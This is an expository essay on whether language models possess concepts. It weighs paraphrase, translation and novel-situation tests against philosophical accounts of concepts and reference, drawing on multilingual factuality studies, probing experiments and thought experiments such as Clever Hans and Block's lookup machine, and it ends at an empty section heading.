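# Whether neural networks possess concepts: tests by paraphrase, translation and novel contexts

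## What is meant by a concept and by a language model

In philosophy and cognitive science, a concept is a mental representation of a thing, kind, property or relation that can be part of many different thoughts. Someone with the concept of a bird can think that birds fly, that birds have feathers, or that there is no bird in the garden. Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they answer questions about birds and nearly everything else. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems have concepts or produce the right words in some other way.

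In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions about Nigerian official statistics in five languages. The models were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3, Mistral Large 3 and two small models adapted to African languages, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1. The answers to one question, on the age range of the women interviewed in Nigeria's 2024 Demographic and Health Survey, illustrate the difficulty. All eight models gave the correct range, 15 to 49, in English, seven in Nigerian Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá. So four models answered correctly in English but not in Yorùbá, although the fact was the same and a pair of numbers takes little skill to express.

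One explanation of the English successes is that the models have the concepts the question calls for (woman, age, survey) and have stored a fact in terms of them. The other assumes much less. Surveys of this type usually interview women aged 15 to 49, so "women", "interviewed" and "15 to 49" often appear close together in English reports. A system could learn to produce the figure whenever those English words turn up, without representing women, ages or surveys. It would then be responding to a surface feature, a property of an input's form (such as its words, word order, script or layout) rather than its meaning. This feature usually accompanies the fact in English but is missing in Yorùbá, where the answer is wrong.

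The Yorùbá failures don't prove the second explanation, because most English speakers would fail the Yorùbá question too, and they plainly have the concept of a woman. Models also don't always do best in English. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from families including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. Several correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but failed when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili.

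In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, from the tiny Qwen-3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, several English wordings of the same question. They switched off the randomness in the models' choice of words, but some answers still flipped between right and wrong. They draw the same contrast between a model that captures the underlying meaning and one that relies on "superficial cues".

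### Concept, word and conception

A concept is different from the word for it. English speakers who say "bird" and French speakers who say "oiseau" can have the same concept. The word "bank" can express two concepts, one for rivers and one for money. People can also have concepts they know no word for. A system might therefore use a word fluently in one language without having the concept, or have the concept but use some of the words for it badly.

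A conception is the body of information that a thinker associates with a concept. An ornithologist and a six-year-old have very different conceptions of birds, but they can still disagree about whether a bat is a bird, which they could hardly do if they were thinking about different things. Much of the psychology of concepts is really about conceptions: the typical features by which people recognise a bird, the particular birds they remember, and their theories of what makes an animal the kind of animal it is. People use different parts of this information on different occasions.

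Conceptions can be badly wrong. A patient may believe that arthritis occurs in the muscles, when it is a disease of the joints. Many philosophers hold that the patient still has the concept of arthritis, which is why the belief is a mistake about arthritis and not a truth about some other ailment. They think that what a concept refers to depends partly on how the thinker is connected to the world, and not only on what the thinker believes.

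This distinction affects how to interpret tests of factual knowledge. The age range of the women in a survey is part of a conception, so a model that never learned it is missing a detail. None of the eight models got more than 31% of the Nigerian statistics right in any language, but such low scores are very weak evidence that they lack the concept of, for example, a fertility rate. A model that answers correctly, then fails when the wording or language changes, provides stronger evidence.

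Having a concept also takes more than the ability to sort examples. English speakers easily tell the sounds /r/ and /l/ apart, but a listener can do this without having any representation of /r/ to use in deliberate thought. An image classifier that attaches the label "dog" to the right photographs may be in the same position. For it to have the concept of a dog, whatever it uses to sort the pictures would also have to be available for other thoughts, such as that dogs are mammals or that the dog has gone. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this free recombination a formal requirement, the generality constraint. Nor does poor sorting show that a concept is missing, since someone with the concept of a bird may misjudge a penguin, and some concepts, such as that of a particular person, hardly serve for sorting at all.

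Some definitions also require the thoughts involved to be conscious and deliberate. Under these definitions, researchers would have to settle whether a neural network is conscious before answering any question about its concepts. They can test the weaker requirement, that one representation be reusable across many contexts, without knowing whether the network is conscious.

### How a language model works

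A language model computes which piece of text is likely to come next. The pieces are tokens, which are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the start of a text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability,

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

that is, the probability that it is the i-th token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a trained model gives "be" a high probability. To produce a longer text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the lengthened text.

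The model first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models whose vectors each held between 3,072 and 8,192 numbers. A token starts with the same vector in every text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the vector for "it" can come to carry information about the class. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's vectors.

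A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets them, and they then stay the same from one question to the next. The activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular input, and they change with every input. If the model has the concept of a bird, its lasting ability to use that concept would lie in the weights, and each use would be something in the activations.

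This design explains why wording can matter so much. The English survey question and its Yorùbá counterpart share little besides "NDHS" and "2024", so they enter the network as two different lists of vectors. The architecture does not guarantee that later layers will represent them similarly, so a model that treats them alike has learned to do so.

In pretraining, the first stage of learning, the network predicts each next token in text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words in total. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, first on examples of requests with good responses and then on people's rankings of its responses,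 so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. The most advanced models go through another stage, in which they learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

### "It only predicts the next token"

Some critics conclude from this description that a language model has no concepts and does no reasoning, because a network trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call this the redescription fallacy. They argue that the critics overlook fine-tuning, which optimises the model for something other than predicting the next word of existing text, and that they confuse the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does.

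I'd

 like a cup of tea is a sentence whose last word a network could get right from word counts alone. Other texts are harder. After "The keys to the cabinet", the right verb is "are", and a network that goes by the nearest noun will choose "is". One that keeps track of the subject will predict better, so training on prediction favours tracking the subject. Millière and Buckner report evidence that this happens. Networks trained only on text in which the verb stood next to its subject still chose the right form when many words came between the two. When experimenters erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, its verbs stopped agreeing reliably. Predicting tokens and representing grammar are therefore compatible, and the second mistake would be a mistake even about a base model that nobody had fine-tuned.

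The objective doesn't guarantee such a result either. In 2023 researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations, and when they altered the activations to flip a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it seemed to have a map of the board. Later analyses, which Millière and Buckner also describe, found a less tidy "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules that together usually give the right move. Memorising sequences would also lower the prediction error somewhat. The training objective is compatible with all of these possibilities, so someone has to examine the trained network to choose between them.

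### Performance and competence

A language model's answers are the easiest thing to examine. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a given occasion, from competence, which is the underlying ability. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar, and a pupil who copies the right answer may not know any algebra. Millière and Buckner call performance "at best defeasible evidence" of competence, meaning that further facts can overturn it.

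Success on a test can be misleading if the question, or something close to it, was in the training text, or if a surface feature happened to correlate with the right answer. Either could be true of the survey question. Its answer is in a public report, and Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the models had seen their sources.

A model's failure can also mislead, because the fault sometimes lies outside the model. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) traces some apparent failures in other languages to bad translations. In one English arithmetic problem, glasses cost $5, but "every second glass" costs 60% of that price. The German version applied the discount to every additional glass. Four glasses cost $16 in the English version and $14 in the German, so a model that solved the German problem correctly would have been marked wrong. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory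 in the age of AI* (2025) describes a similar problem with a standard physics test. GPT-4o and o1, two models from 2024, answered 19 of its questions five times each in English and made no mistakes in 190 answers. Errors that appeared after translation could have come from chance variation, a flawed translation, a flawed translation back into English, or trouble solving the problem in the other language, and only the last concerns the model's ability in that language.

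For the Nigerian questions, Afolabi and colleagues checked whether the models simply had trouble putting their answers into the local language. They left the questions unchanged but asked for answers in English. Average accuracy on the Yorùbá questions rose by only 1.9 percentage points, and they conclude that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not know it. That conclusion seems too strong for the survey question, where all four models that failed in Yorùbá had produced the figure in English. The check makes it unlikely that the models failed because they had trouble expressing the answer, but they may have had trouble understanding the question.

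Ahmad and colleagues looked for competence that a network's outputs don't show. They gave eight models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, 1,500 true and false claims in eight languages, and measured how often each model rated a true claim above a false one. Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information out of a network's activations, on the activations from the Arabic claims. It scored 0.871. The activations evidently contained information that separated true claims from false ones, but the model's ratings did not reflect it.

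A probe alone is weak evidence, because it may pick up information that the network never uses. But Ahmad and colleagues also shifted and rotated the Arabic activations, at no more than three layers, to align them with the English ones. They changed no weights, and the score for the model's own verdicts in Arabic rose to 0.841. So in this case poor performance concealed an ability. Across the eight models, however, they estimate that slightly more than half of the average gap between English and the other languages arose because the activations encoded the information less well in those languages.

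Prompts can also uncover hidden abilities. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) told six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, to consider where a fact came from, choose a language to reason in, and then answer in the language of the question. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions rose by 15 to 16 percentage points, compared with 6 to 7 points when the models reasoned in the question's language. The weights therefore already contained at least some of the facts that the models had failed to give.

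A correct answer to one wording of a question does not prove that a model has a concept, because a model that merely reacts to a familiar phrase will also be right on the wording that contains the phrase and wrong on the others. Faghih and colleagues come close to treating any success as proof of hidden competence. They count a correct answer to even one wording as strong evidence that the model has the knowledge, because lucky guesses are rare when the model must write out its own answer. This argument addresses luck but not surface features. The same mix of right and wrong answers can come from a concept that the model applies unreliably or from no concept at all, and which description fits depends on what having a concept requires.

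## What possessing a concept requires

Most of the conditions philosophers have proposed for having a concept belong to one of four families. A thinker may need to combine the concept freely with other concepts, to draw the right inferences with it, to tell its instances from other things, or to have a representation that refers to those instances. Many philosophers require more than one of these.

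The concept of a rash is a useful example because people ask chatbots about rashes, and chatbots have no skin. Suppose a user types "Itchy red patches came up on my calf overnight", and a language model answers that this sounds like a rash. Whether the model has the concept of a rash depends on what else, if anything, possessing a concept requires.

### Free recombination

Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), is that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must be able to think that a is G and that b is F. For example, someone who can think that Ana's arm has a rash and that Ben's knee is swollen must be able to think that Ben's knee has a rash. Evans held that thinking a thought means using separate abilities together, such as the ability to think of Ana's arm and the ability to think of something as having a rash. If someone could think of rashes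 only on Ana's arm, these abilities wouldn't be separate.

Under the generality constraint, a thinker with concepts of 20 body parts and 10 symptoms must be capable of all 200 simple thoughts that combine them. Abilities with this structure are called systematic. An engineer could produce them by storing 200 unrelated representations, one for each thought, or by storing 30 reusable representations and a rule for combining them. Both systems would be systematic, but only the second would be compositional, meaning that the content of each thought depends on the content of its parts. Compositional representations would explain why human thought is systematic, and Fodor and Pylyshyn challenged defenders of neural networks to explain it without them. But the generality constraint requires only systematicity, so a network could satisfy it without having anything like words in its activations.

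*Putting Thoughts to Work* (Camp, 2009) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger way of satisfying the constraint. Suppose an animal can represent a green fruit and a blue bug. It satisfies the weaker version if it would also represent a blue fruit on seeing one, even if it could do nothing useful with the thought. To satisfy the stronger version, it must be able to form new combinations without perceiving them first. A language model that responds sensibly when a user reports a rash on Ben's knee satisfies the weaker version for that thought. It comes closer to the stronger version if, on reading about a painful rash on one side of the body, it considers shingles and asks whether the pain came first. The user's message prompts this question but doesn't mention shingles.

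Philosophers disagree about how freely a thinker must be able to recombine concepts. Evans exempted nonsensical combinations such as "Caesar is a prime number". Others count even these as thoughts, since anyone who understands the sentence can infer from it that Caesar isn't divisible by four. *The generality of particular thought* rejects a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one. Quilty-Dunn denies that concepts have to be independent of current stimuli, and agrees with Fodor that they are simply representations of a certain sort, which don't require any particular mental ability. If that is right, a system that can't recombine its representations might still have concepts.

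New situations provide the most direct test of recombination. A user might report a rash under a watch strap worn around the ankle, which few texts describe, and a system that can recombine its concepts should suspect the strap. A correct answer is good evidence if the combination was absent from the training text. But testers can try only a small share of the possible combinations, and a wrong answer might come from ignorance about straps rather than an inability to recombine concepts. Paraphrases and translations test recombination much less, because they don't change the content of the thought. A model that gives the same answer about a "rash" and a "skin eruption" isn't tied to one word, but it hasn't had to form a new thought.

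### Inferential role

A parrot can learn to say "red" whenever it sees something red. The philosopher Robert Brandom argues that the parrot lacks the concept, because it doesn't treat "red" as implying "coloured" or ruling out "green". He built on Wilfrid Sellars, who held that a word's meaning is its role in a practice that leads from perception to statements, from some statements to others, and from statements to action. Brandom adds that whoever makes a statement takes on a commitment, which has consequences and can be challenged by others. If a model can have commitments at all, calling some patches a rash commits it to their being on skin.

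Christopher Peacocke made this approach more precise in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), where he gave individual concepts their own possession conditions. To have the concept of conjunction, for example, a thinker must find the following inferences compelling without needing any further reason, and must find them so because of their form:

- from A and B separately, infer "A and B";
- from "A and B", infer A;
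- from "A and B", infer B.

Few concepts have such neat conditions. A doctor who sees a rash that doesn't fade under pressure infers that the patient may have meningitis, but a child doesn't. If every inference counted, the doctor and the child would have different concepts of a rash, and hardly any two people would share a concept. If only some count, we need a way to tell which, and W. V. Quine doubted that any principled line separates the inferences that fix a word's meaning from those that express beliefs about the world. Even the rules for logical words have apparent counterexamples. The logician Vann McGee argued in 1985 that the rule "from 'if A then B' and A, infer B" sometimes fails, but as Timothy Williamson points out, McGee plainly still understands "if".

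Language models are promising candidates for having concepts of this kind, since they learn from the relations among words. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, names Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill among those who think models have inferential semantics (meaning that comes from relations between expressions) but not referential semantics. Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that many meaningful terms have no discernible referent, so meaning needn't require reference.

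Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that even a model that follows the rules for "and" perfectly may not mean anything by it. An electronic AND-gate has the same structure, since it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, but its ones and zeros might stand for high and low voltage or for bright and dim lamps. The rules define conjunction only if the things "and" joins are already thoughts that can be true or false. This objection is strongest against a single word on its own. A model's "and" is connected to "both", "or" and thousands of other words, and this larger pattern has fewer plausible interpretations than an AND-gate does, though it may still have more than one.

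Paraphrase is more informative on this account than on Evans's. Part of the inferential role of "I have a rash" is that it has much the same consequences as "my skin has come out in a rash", so a model that affirms one and denies the other is inconsistent. Translation tests for the same consistency across languages. But a model could treat equivalent sentences alike and still draw no conclusions from any of them, so testers also need new situations. For example, if a user with a rash on one shoulder mentions an appointment to have that shoulder tattooed, a model that grasps what follows from having a rash would suggest postponing it. None of these tests can settle which inferences are essential to the concept.

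### Telling instances apart

Some philosophers think that having a concept is an ability, above all the ability to tell what falls under the concept from what doesn't. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, applies an undemanding account of this kind to neural networks, one that doesn't require mental states or consciousness. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under it, from its meaning. A network has the extension of "cat" if its activations separate cats from other things. Even this account is partly inferentialist, because a network has the meaning of "cat" to the extent that it also represents some inferential relations, for example that cats are animals and usually have fur.

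Räz also explains why examples alone don't settle which concept a network has learned. Researchers had trained an image network to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, and reported that it had learned the concept of an aeroplane in the process. But where a person sees an aeroplane, the network could be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The number of rival hypotheses doubles with each untested kind of case, so ten untested kinds leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of sorting them into instances and non-instances, all of which agree with every example so far.

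An image model that learned about rashes from photographs of pale skin might be responding only to red patches. Rashes on dark skin often look purple or grey, and some birthmarks are red, so testing the model on pictures of both would show whether it is. A text-only model that sorts descriptions might rely on the word "itchy". Testers could check this with a paraphrase that avoids the word and a sentence about an itchy jumper. Translation replaces nearly all the familiar words at once, and new situations show how far the model's ability extends.

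But some properties go together in every real case. In Quine's example, all creatures with hearts also have kidneys, so sorting animals would never reveal which of the two properties someone had in mind. To find out, testers would have to ask what follows from having a heart, which would test inferences rather than sorting.

### Reference to things in the world

For Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan, a concept is a representation that stands in the right relation to what it is about. They disagree about the relation. In Dretske's theory it starts with information. A state carries the information that someone has a rash if, in suitable background conditions,

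P(rash | state) = 1.

Other philosophers require only that a rash be more probable when the state is present, so that P(rash | state) > P(rash). Dretske's theory also requires the state to have acquired the function of carrying this information, for instance during learning.

In Fodor's theory, a concept refers to the cause that its other causes depend on. Zebras cause people to think "zebra", and so do mules painted to look like zebras. The mules have this effect only because zebras do, and the reverse isn't true, so the concept refers to zebras. In Millikan's theory, reference depends on history. Natural selection or learning preserved a representation because it guided successful behaviour, and the representation refers to whatever it had to correspond to for that behaviour to succeed. All three theories allow people to be badly wrong about rashes while still thinking about them.

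Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), compare language models with several theories of this kind and conclude that the models satisfy their main conditions. Probes can read information about the world from a model's activations, and altering the activations changes its outputs. Training also favours weights that reduce error, much as natural selection favours traits that improve fitness. Goldstein and Levinstein think either process can give a system a function, even though mutation is random and training adjusts weights in a useful direction. They concede that even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of the conditions to a degree, so satisfying a few of them is hardly enough to have the concept of a rash.

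Tests of a model's answers cannot establish what its words refer to. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet just like Earth, except that its rivers and lakes contain a different substance from water. The inhabitants also call it "water", but they are referring to their own substance. Two identical language models could learn from identical text on two planets where "rash" names different conditions. They would give the same answers to every paraphrase, translation and new question while referring to different conditions.

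Paraphrase and translation tests can narrow down what an internal state responds to. If the same state occurs for "rash", "skin eruption" and the French "éruption cutanée", it doesn't carry information about just one English word. But it might carry information about mentions of rashes, which accompany the state more reliably than actual rashes do.

### Butlin's argument about GPT-3 and chatbots

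In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could not represent rashes but that a medical chatbot could. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and its only training was to predict text. Butlin's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state represents skin only if it has a function that concerns skin, and the parts of a system get such functions from the function of the whole.
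2. Only a function that shaped the system counts. Finding a new use for it later doesn't change what it represents.
3. GPT-3's training gave it a purely linguistic function, to continue texts in a probable way.
4. It needs only information about language to do this, so it can represent the word "skin" but not skin.
5. The function of a medical chatbot is to diagnose people and recommend what they should do, so it would need to represent their skin and their symptoms.
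6. If its representations recombine systematically, they can be concepts.
7. The public meanings of words help to determine which concepts a language user has, so the chatbot could share ours.

Søgaard attacks the idea that a model's history can make such a difference. Suppose developers start training a language model as a chatbot, but it already does so well that none of its weights change. The language model and the chatbot are then identical, yet only the chatbot would refer to anything. If people copied both files and shared them online, only some of the copies would understand language. Søgaard calls this absurd. It seems less absurd given that other things also depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote, for example, still isn't money. But Butlin's view is awkward for experimenters, because no test of the two models could reveal which one had the concept of a rash.

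The step from GPT-3's function to what it represents is weaker. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly without seeing any examples first. Butlin explains this by saying that it had learned which sentences are common. It could name Richard I as the king before John because people often write that John succeeded him, and for the same reason it would probably repeat popular misconceptions. This explanation works less well for sentences that nobody has written before. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that representing rashes could help a system predict a new medical report, just as tracking the subject of a sentence helps it predict the verb. They add that the opposing argument would also count against human thought, since natural selection shaped people to survive and reproduce, but they represent many other things in the process.

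Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, and asked in which direction the 1 lay. Even when the examples they gave it covered only directions such as north and east, GPT-3 could answer correctly for south and west. It had evidently learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and could apply this to the layout of a grid. This does not prove that it represented directions in the world, but it makes it harder to maintain that GPT-3 had learned only which words go together.

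Butlin's description of GPT-3's training no longer fits the leading models. Developers now also fine-tune models on people's ratings and train them on tasks with checkable solutions, such as writing a program that runs, and many models learn from images too. By Butlin's criterion, these stages help determine a model's functions because they shape its weights, but not all of them give it functions that concern the world beyond its text. If raters reward answers that merely sound good, the model's function may be to please them, but if they check its diagnoses, its function concerns the patients' skin. So even if Butlin's argument is sound for GPT-3, it doesn't show that today's models lack the concept of a rash.

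The last premise relies on social externalism, the view that the meanings of words in a community partly determine what its members think about when they use those words. This view developed from work by Putnam and Tyler Burge, and explains how the patient who expects arthritis in a muscle can still have the concept of arthritis. Butlin considers three ways this might work. The first is deference, in which non-experts share the experts' concept because they are ready to accept correction. A chatbot would defer in this sense if it called a marker-pen drawing on someone's arm a "tattoo" and stopped when the user corrected it. The second is that people treat a word as automatically having the same reference whoever uses it, so a newcomer who picks up the word inherits its reference. The third is that people use one another's reports rather like scientific instruments. A chatbot could keep track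 of headaches by relying on users who say they have one.

All three would let a chatbot share concepts with people despite never having felt or seen anything. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, understood English and wrote books in it. A chatbot's conception of headaches would be stranger than Keller's of red, because the chatbot would have textbook knowledge but no experience of any sensation. Some philosophers think that concepts such as pain require the corresponding experience, and if they are right, a chatbot without experience can't have those concepts. It might still have the concept of a rash, because a rash is a condition of the skin and not a sensation.

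But social externalism doesn't support Butlin's contrast between chatbots and language models. Søgaard points out that a language model also learns from experts if the people who wrote its training texts count as experts, since training corrects uses of a word that differ from theirs. Social externalism also explains only which concept a system has, given that it has one, so it can't show that a system has any concepts.

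### Whether a model's words mean anything

Some critics deny that language models can refer to anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem in 2020 with an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in two castaways' messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. It may use "coconut" correctly without ever having encountered one. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that language models already gave plausible answers to such questions, and consider an octopus that the castaways never detect. Its messages still seem to get all their meaning from the people who read them.

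Coelho Mollo and Millière think that people in this debate confuse five kinds of grounding. Referential grounding connects a representation to things in the world, sensorimotor grounding connects it to perceptions and movements, and relational grounding connects it to other words. In communicative grounding, speakers make sure that they understand each other, and in epistemic grounding, a system draws on a store of facts. Only referential grounding solves the octopus's problem. Linking the word "rash" to an image of a rash connects one representation to another, but doesn't explain what makes the image about rashes. For this reason, they deny that a model needs images or a body for referential grounding, or that either would be enough.

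Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models nevertheless have referential grounding, because training on human feedback places them in the right causal and historical relations to the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that they also allow that models without this training can achieve referential grounding in limited domains. The same work asks what is gained if such grounding isn't evidence of understanding, a question Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open. They say that grounding is probably not sufficient for understanding, so even if they are right that some models have it, a model might refer to rashes and still fail the inferential conditions for having the concept.

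Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that words mean something only if a speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. They imagine that Sita says a bat is stuck in the window, thinking of the animal, when everyone else can see it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that she has said something false, so her intention must have helped to determine what "bat" meant. They argue that a model has no such intention because "bat" has the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. But only the word's initial vector is the same for both uses, and attention can make the vectors differ in later layers.

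The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye have in mind needn't be conscious. Sita intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat". So to know whether a model has such intentions, one would first have to know whether its words come from concepts, which their argument can't settle independently.

Externalists reply that models don't need specific intentions. In an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so when Lucy repeats the claim she says something false about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who use it for him, and language models also get their words from people.

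Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as her source did, since she could have given it to her pet aardvark instead. They also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but with different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would plausibly have the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that the meanings make no difference to the model. But the same reasoning would apply to people on Putnam's two planets, whose thoughts can be alike from the inside even though their words refer to different substances.

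Søgaard sorts the participants in this debate into five positions:

- Models have syntax but no semantics (Bender and Koller).
- Models have inferential semantics only (Piantadosi and Hill).
- They also refer to things, because the structure of their representations matches the structure of the world (Søgaard's own earlier view).
- They also refer to things, because they belong to chains of communication that lead back to those things (Mandelkern and Linzen).
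- All models have inferential semantics, but only chatbots can refer to things, because they learn from human feedback (Butlin, and Coelho Mollo and Millière).

Søgaard now defends a sixth view, that language models and chatbots have both kinds of semantics and that both internal structure and external history can help fix what they refer to. To support the role of structure, he points out that researchers have built bilingual dictionaries by matching the patterns in two languages' word representations, without any paired examples. He argues that this would have been impossible if the models captured only relations within one language. But such a match connects representations to other representations, so Coelho Mollo and Millière's objection to sensorimotor grounding applies here too. Søgaard himself calls this "weak" referential semantics.

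A causal history connecting a model to things in the world isn't enough for having a concept. Suppose two models trained on the same text both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one has associated "slams" with "door" and the other has associated "Benny" with "door". Both are causally connected to the same writers and, through them, to the same doors, but only the first has learned anything about slamming. A new sentence in which Maria slams something would help to tell the two models apart.

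*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests how history and structure could together give a model's words reference. People's dealings with the world shape their language, which shapes the training data, and training turns patterns in that data into stable structures that influence the model's outputs. Any reference the model has would then derive from human reference. On this view, tests with new wordings and situations can provide evidence of the structure, but the link to the world has to come from the origin of the training text.

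| Account | Paraphrase | Translation | New situation | What answers alone leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recombination | Shows that a response isn't tied to one word | Shows that it isn't tied to one language | Tests the requirement directly | Whether untried combinations would also work |
| Inferential role | Shows whether equivalent sentences have the same consequences | Shows whether inferences carry over to another language | Shows whether the model can draw new conclusions | Which inferences are essential to the concept |
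| Telling instances apart | Can rule out reliance on particular words | Can rule out reliance on one language's words | Shows how far the ability extends | Which of two properties that always occur together the model has learned |
| Reference | Helps to show what a state responds to | Does the same across languages | Can expose accidental associations | What the state refers to, which may depend on history |

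## When sameness of response is evidence of a concept

Tests by paraphrase and translation look for invariance, which means giving the same response, or being in the same internal state, before and after a meaning-preserving change. Let x be an input, f(x) the response to it, and T a change of wording, language or format. The system is invariant if

f(T(x)) = f(x)

for every input x and every meaning-preserving T. Here f can stand for a model's answer or for its activations at some layer. Most models choose their words partly at random, so in practice experimenters estimate how often the answers agree.

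Whether sameness of response is evidence of a concept depends heavily on which changes preserve meaning. *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) treats two sentences as equivalent if each follows from the other, as with "Ana has a rash on her arm" and "there is a rash on Ana's arm". Some datasets of questions use a looser standard and treat two questions as equivalent if they have the same answer. By that standard, "What is the capital of Norway?" and "In which city does the Norwegian parliament sit?" are equivalent, although only someone who knows a little about Norway could tell.

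A series of close paraphrases can also end far from the original meaning. Each step from "a rash" to "irritated skin" to "sore skin" to "a sore" changes the meaning slightly, and a tester would be wrong to require the same diagnosis for "a rash" and "a sore".

### Passing without the concept

A system that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly invariant. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, therefore add a second requirement, selectivity. If x ~ y means that one input is a permitted transformation of the other, the two requirements are:

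- invariance: if x ~ y, then f(x) = f(y);
- selectivity: if f(x) = f(y), then x ~ y.

They had representations of images in mind. Selectivity is too strict a requirement for answers to questions, because the right answer to both "Is Oslo in Norway?" and "Is Rome in Italy?" is "yes". But a system should at least give different answers when the right answers differ.

A horse called Clever Hans, famous in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. He succeeded with different questioners and different kinds of question. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans was watching the questioner, who made a tiny involuntary movement when the taps reached the right number. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong. Rewording the questions would not have revealed this, because Hans would still have done well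 by watching the questioner instead of relying on the words.

In programming tasks, a function's name can be a cue of this sort. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) describes an experiment in which six frontier models wrote 11,853 programs from altered instructions. About 85% of the programs passed the original tests even after the experimenters deleted 90% of the tokens in the instructions, but hiding a descriptive function name cut the pass rate by up to 20 percentage points, however much of the other text remained. Relying on the name isn't a fault in itself, since a human programmer who saw only "is_palindrome" would also guess the task. It is more damaging that fewer than half of the models adapted when a small edit changed the task, for example by reversing a condition or swapping a unit. A test that reworded the instructions but kept the name would not have revealed this failure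 to adapt.

Invariance can also come from the way engineers build a network. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021), Mitchell and Bowers trained two small networks to copy five-digit binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When tested on odd numbers, the ordinary network copied 12% correctly. The other, which used the same weights at every position, copied all of them, although it had never seen a 1 in the last place. It hardly needed the concept of a number to do this, because its design applied whatever it learned about one position to the others.

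The most extreme case is a machine that Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which at least one side talks sensibly. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it responds sensibly to every paraphrase and every change of meaning if the programmers have done their job.

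Block answers the objection that any machine owes its intelligence to its programmers. He replies that if people gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, what it worked out would be its own achievement. But if his machine makes a pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun for that conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour is what matters, not its internal processes.

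If Block is right, no set of answers can guarantee that a system has a concept. But his machine isn't a realistic explanation of what language models do. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words. Even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, 10⁵⁶ would remain, and a network with a trillion (10¹²) weights couldn't store a separate reply to each. Millière and Buckner add that language models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that was not in their training data. Shortcuts like the function name are a much more serious possibility, because they take up little space and training can easily produce them.

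### Failing with the concept

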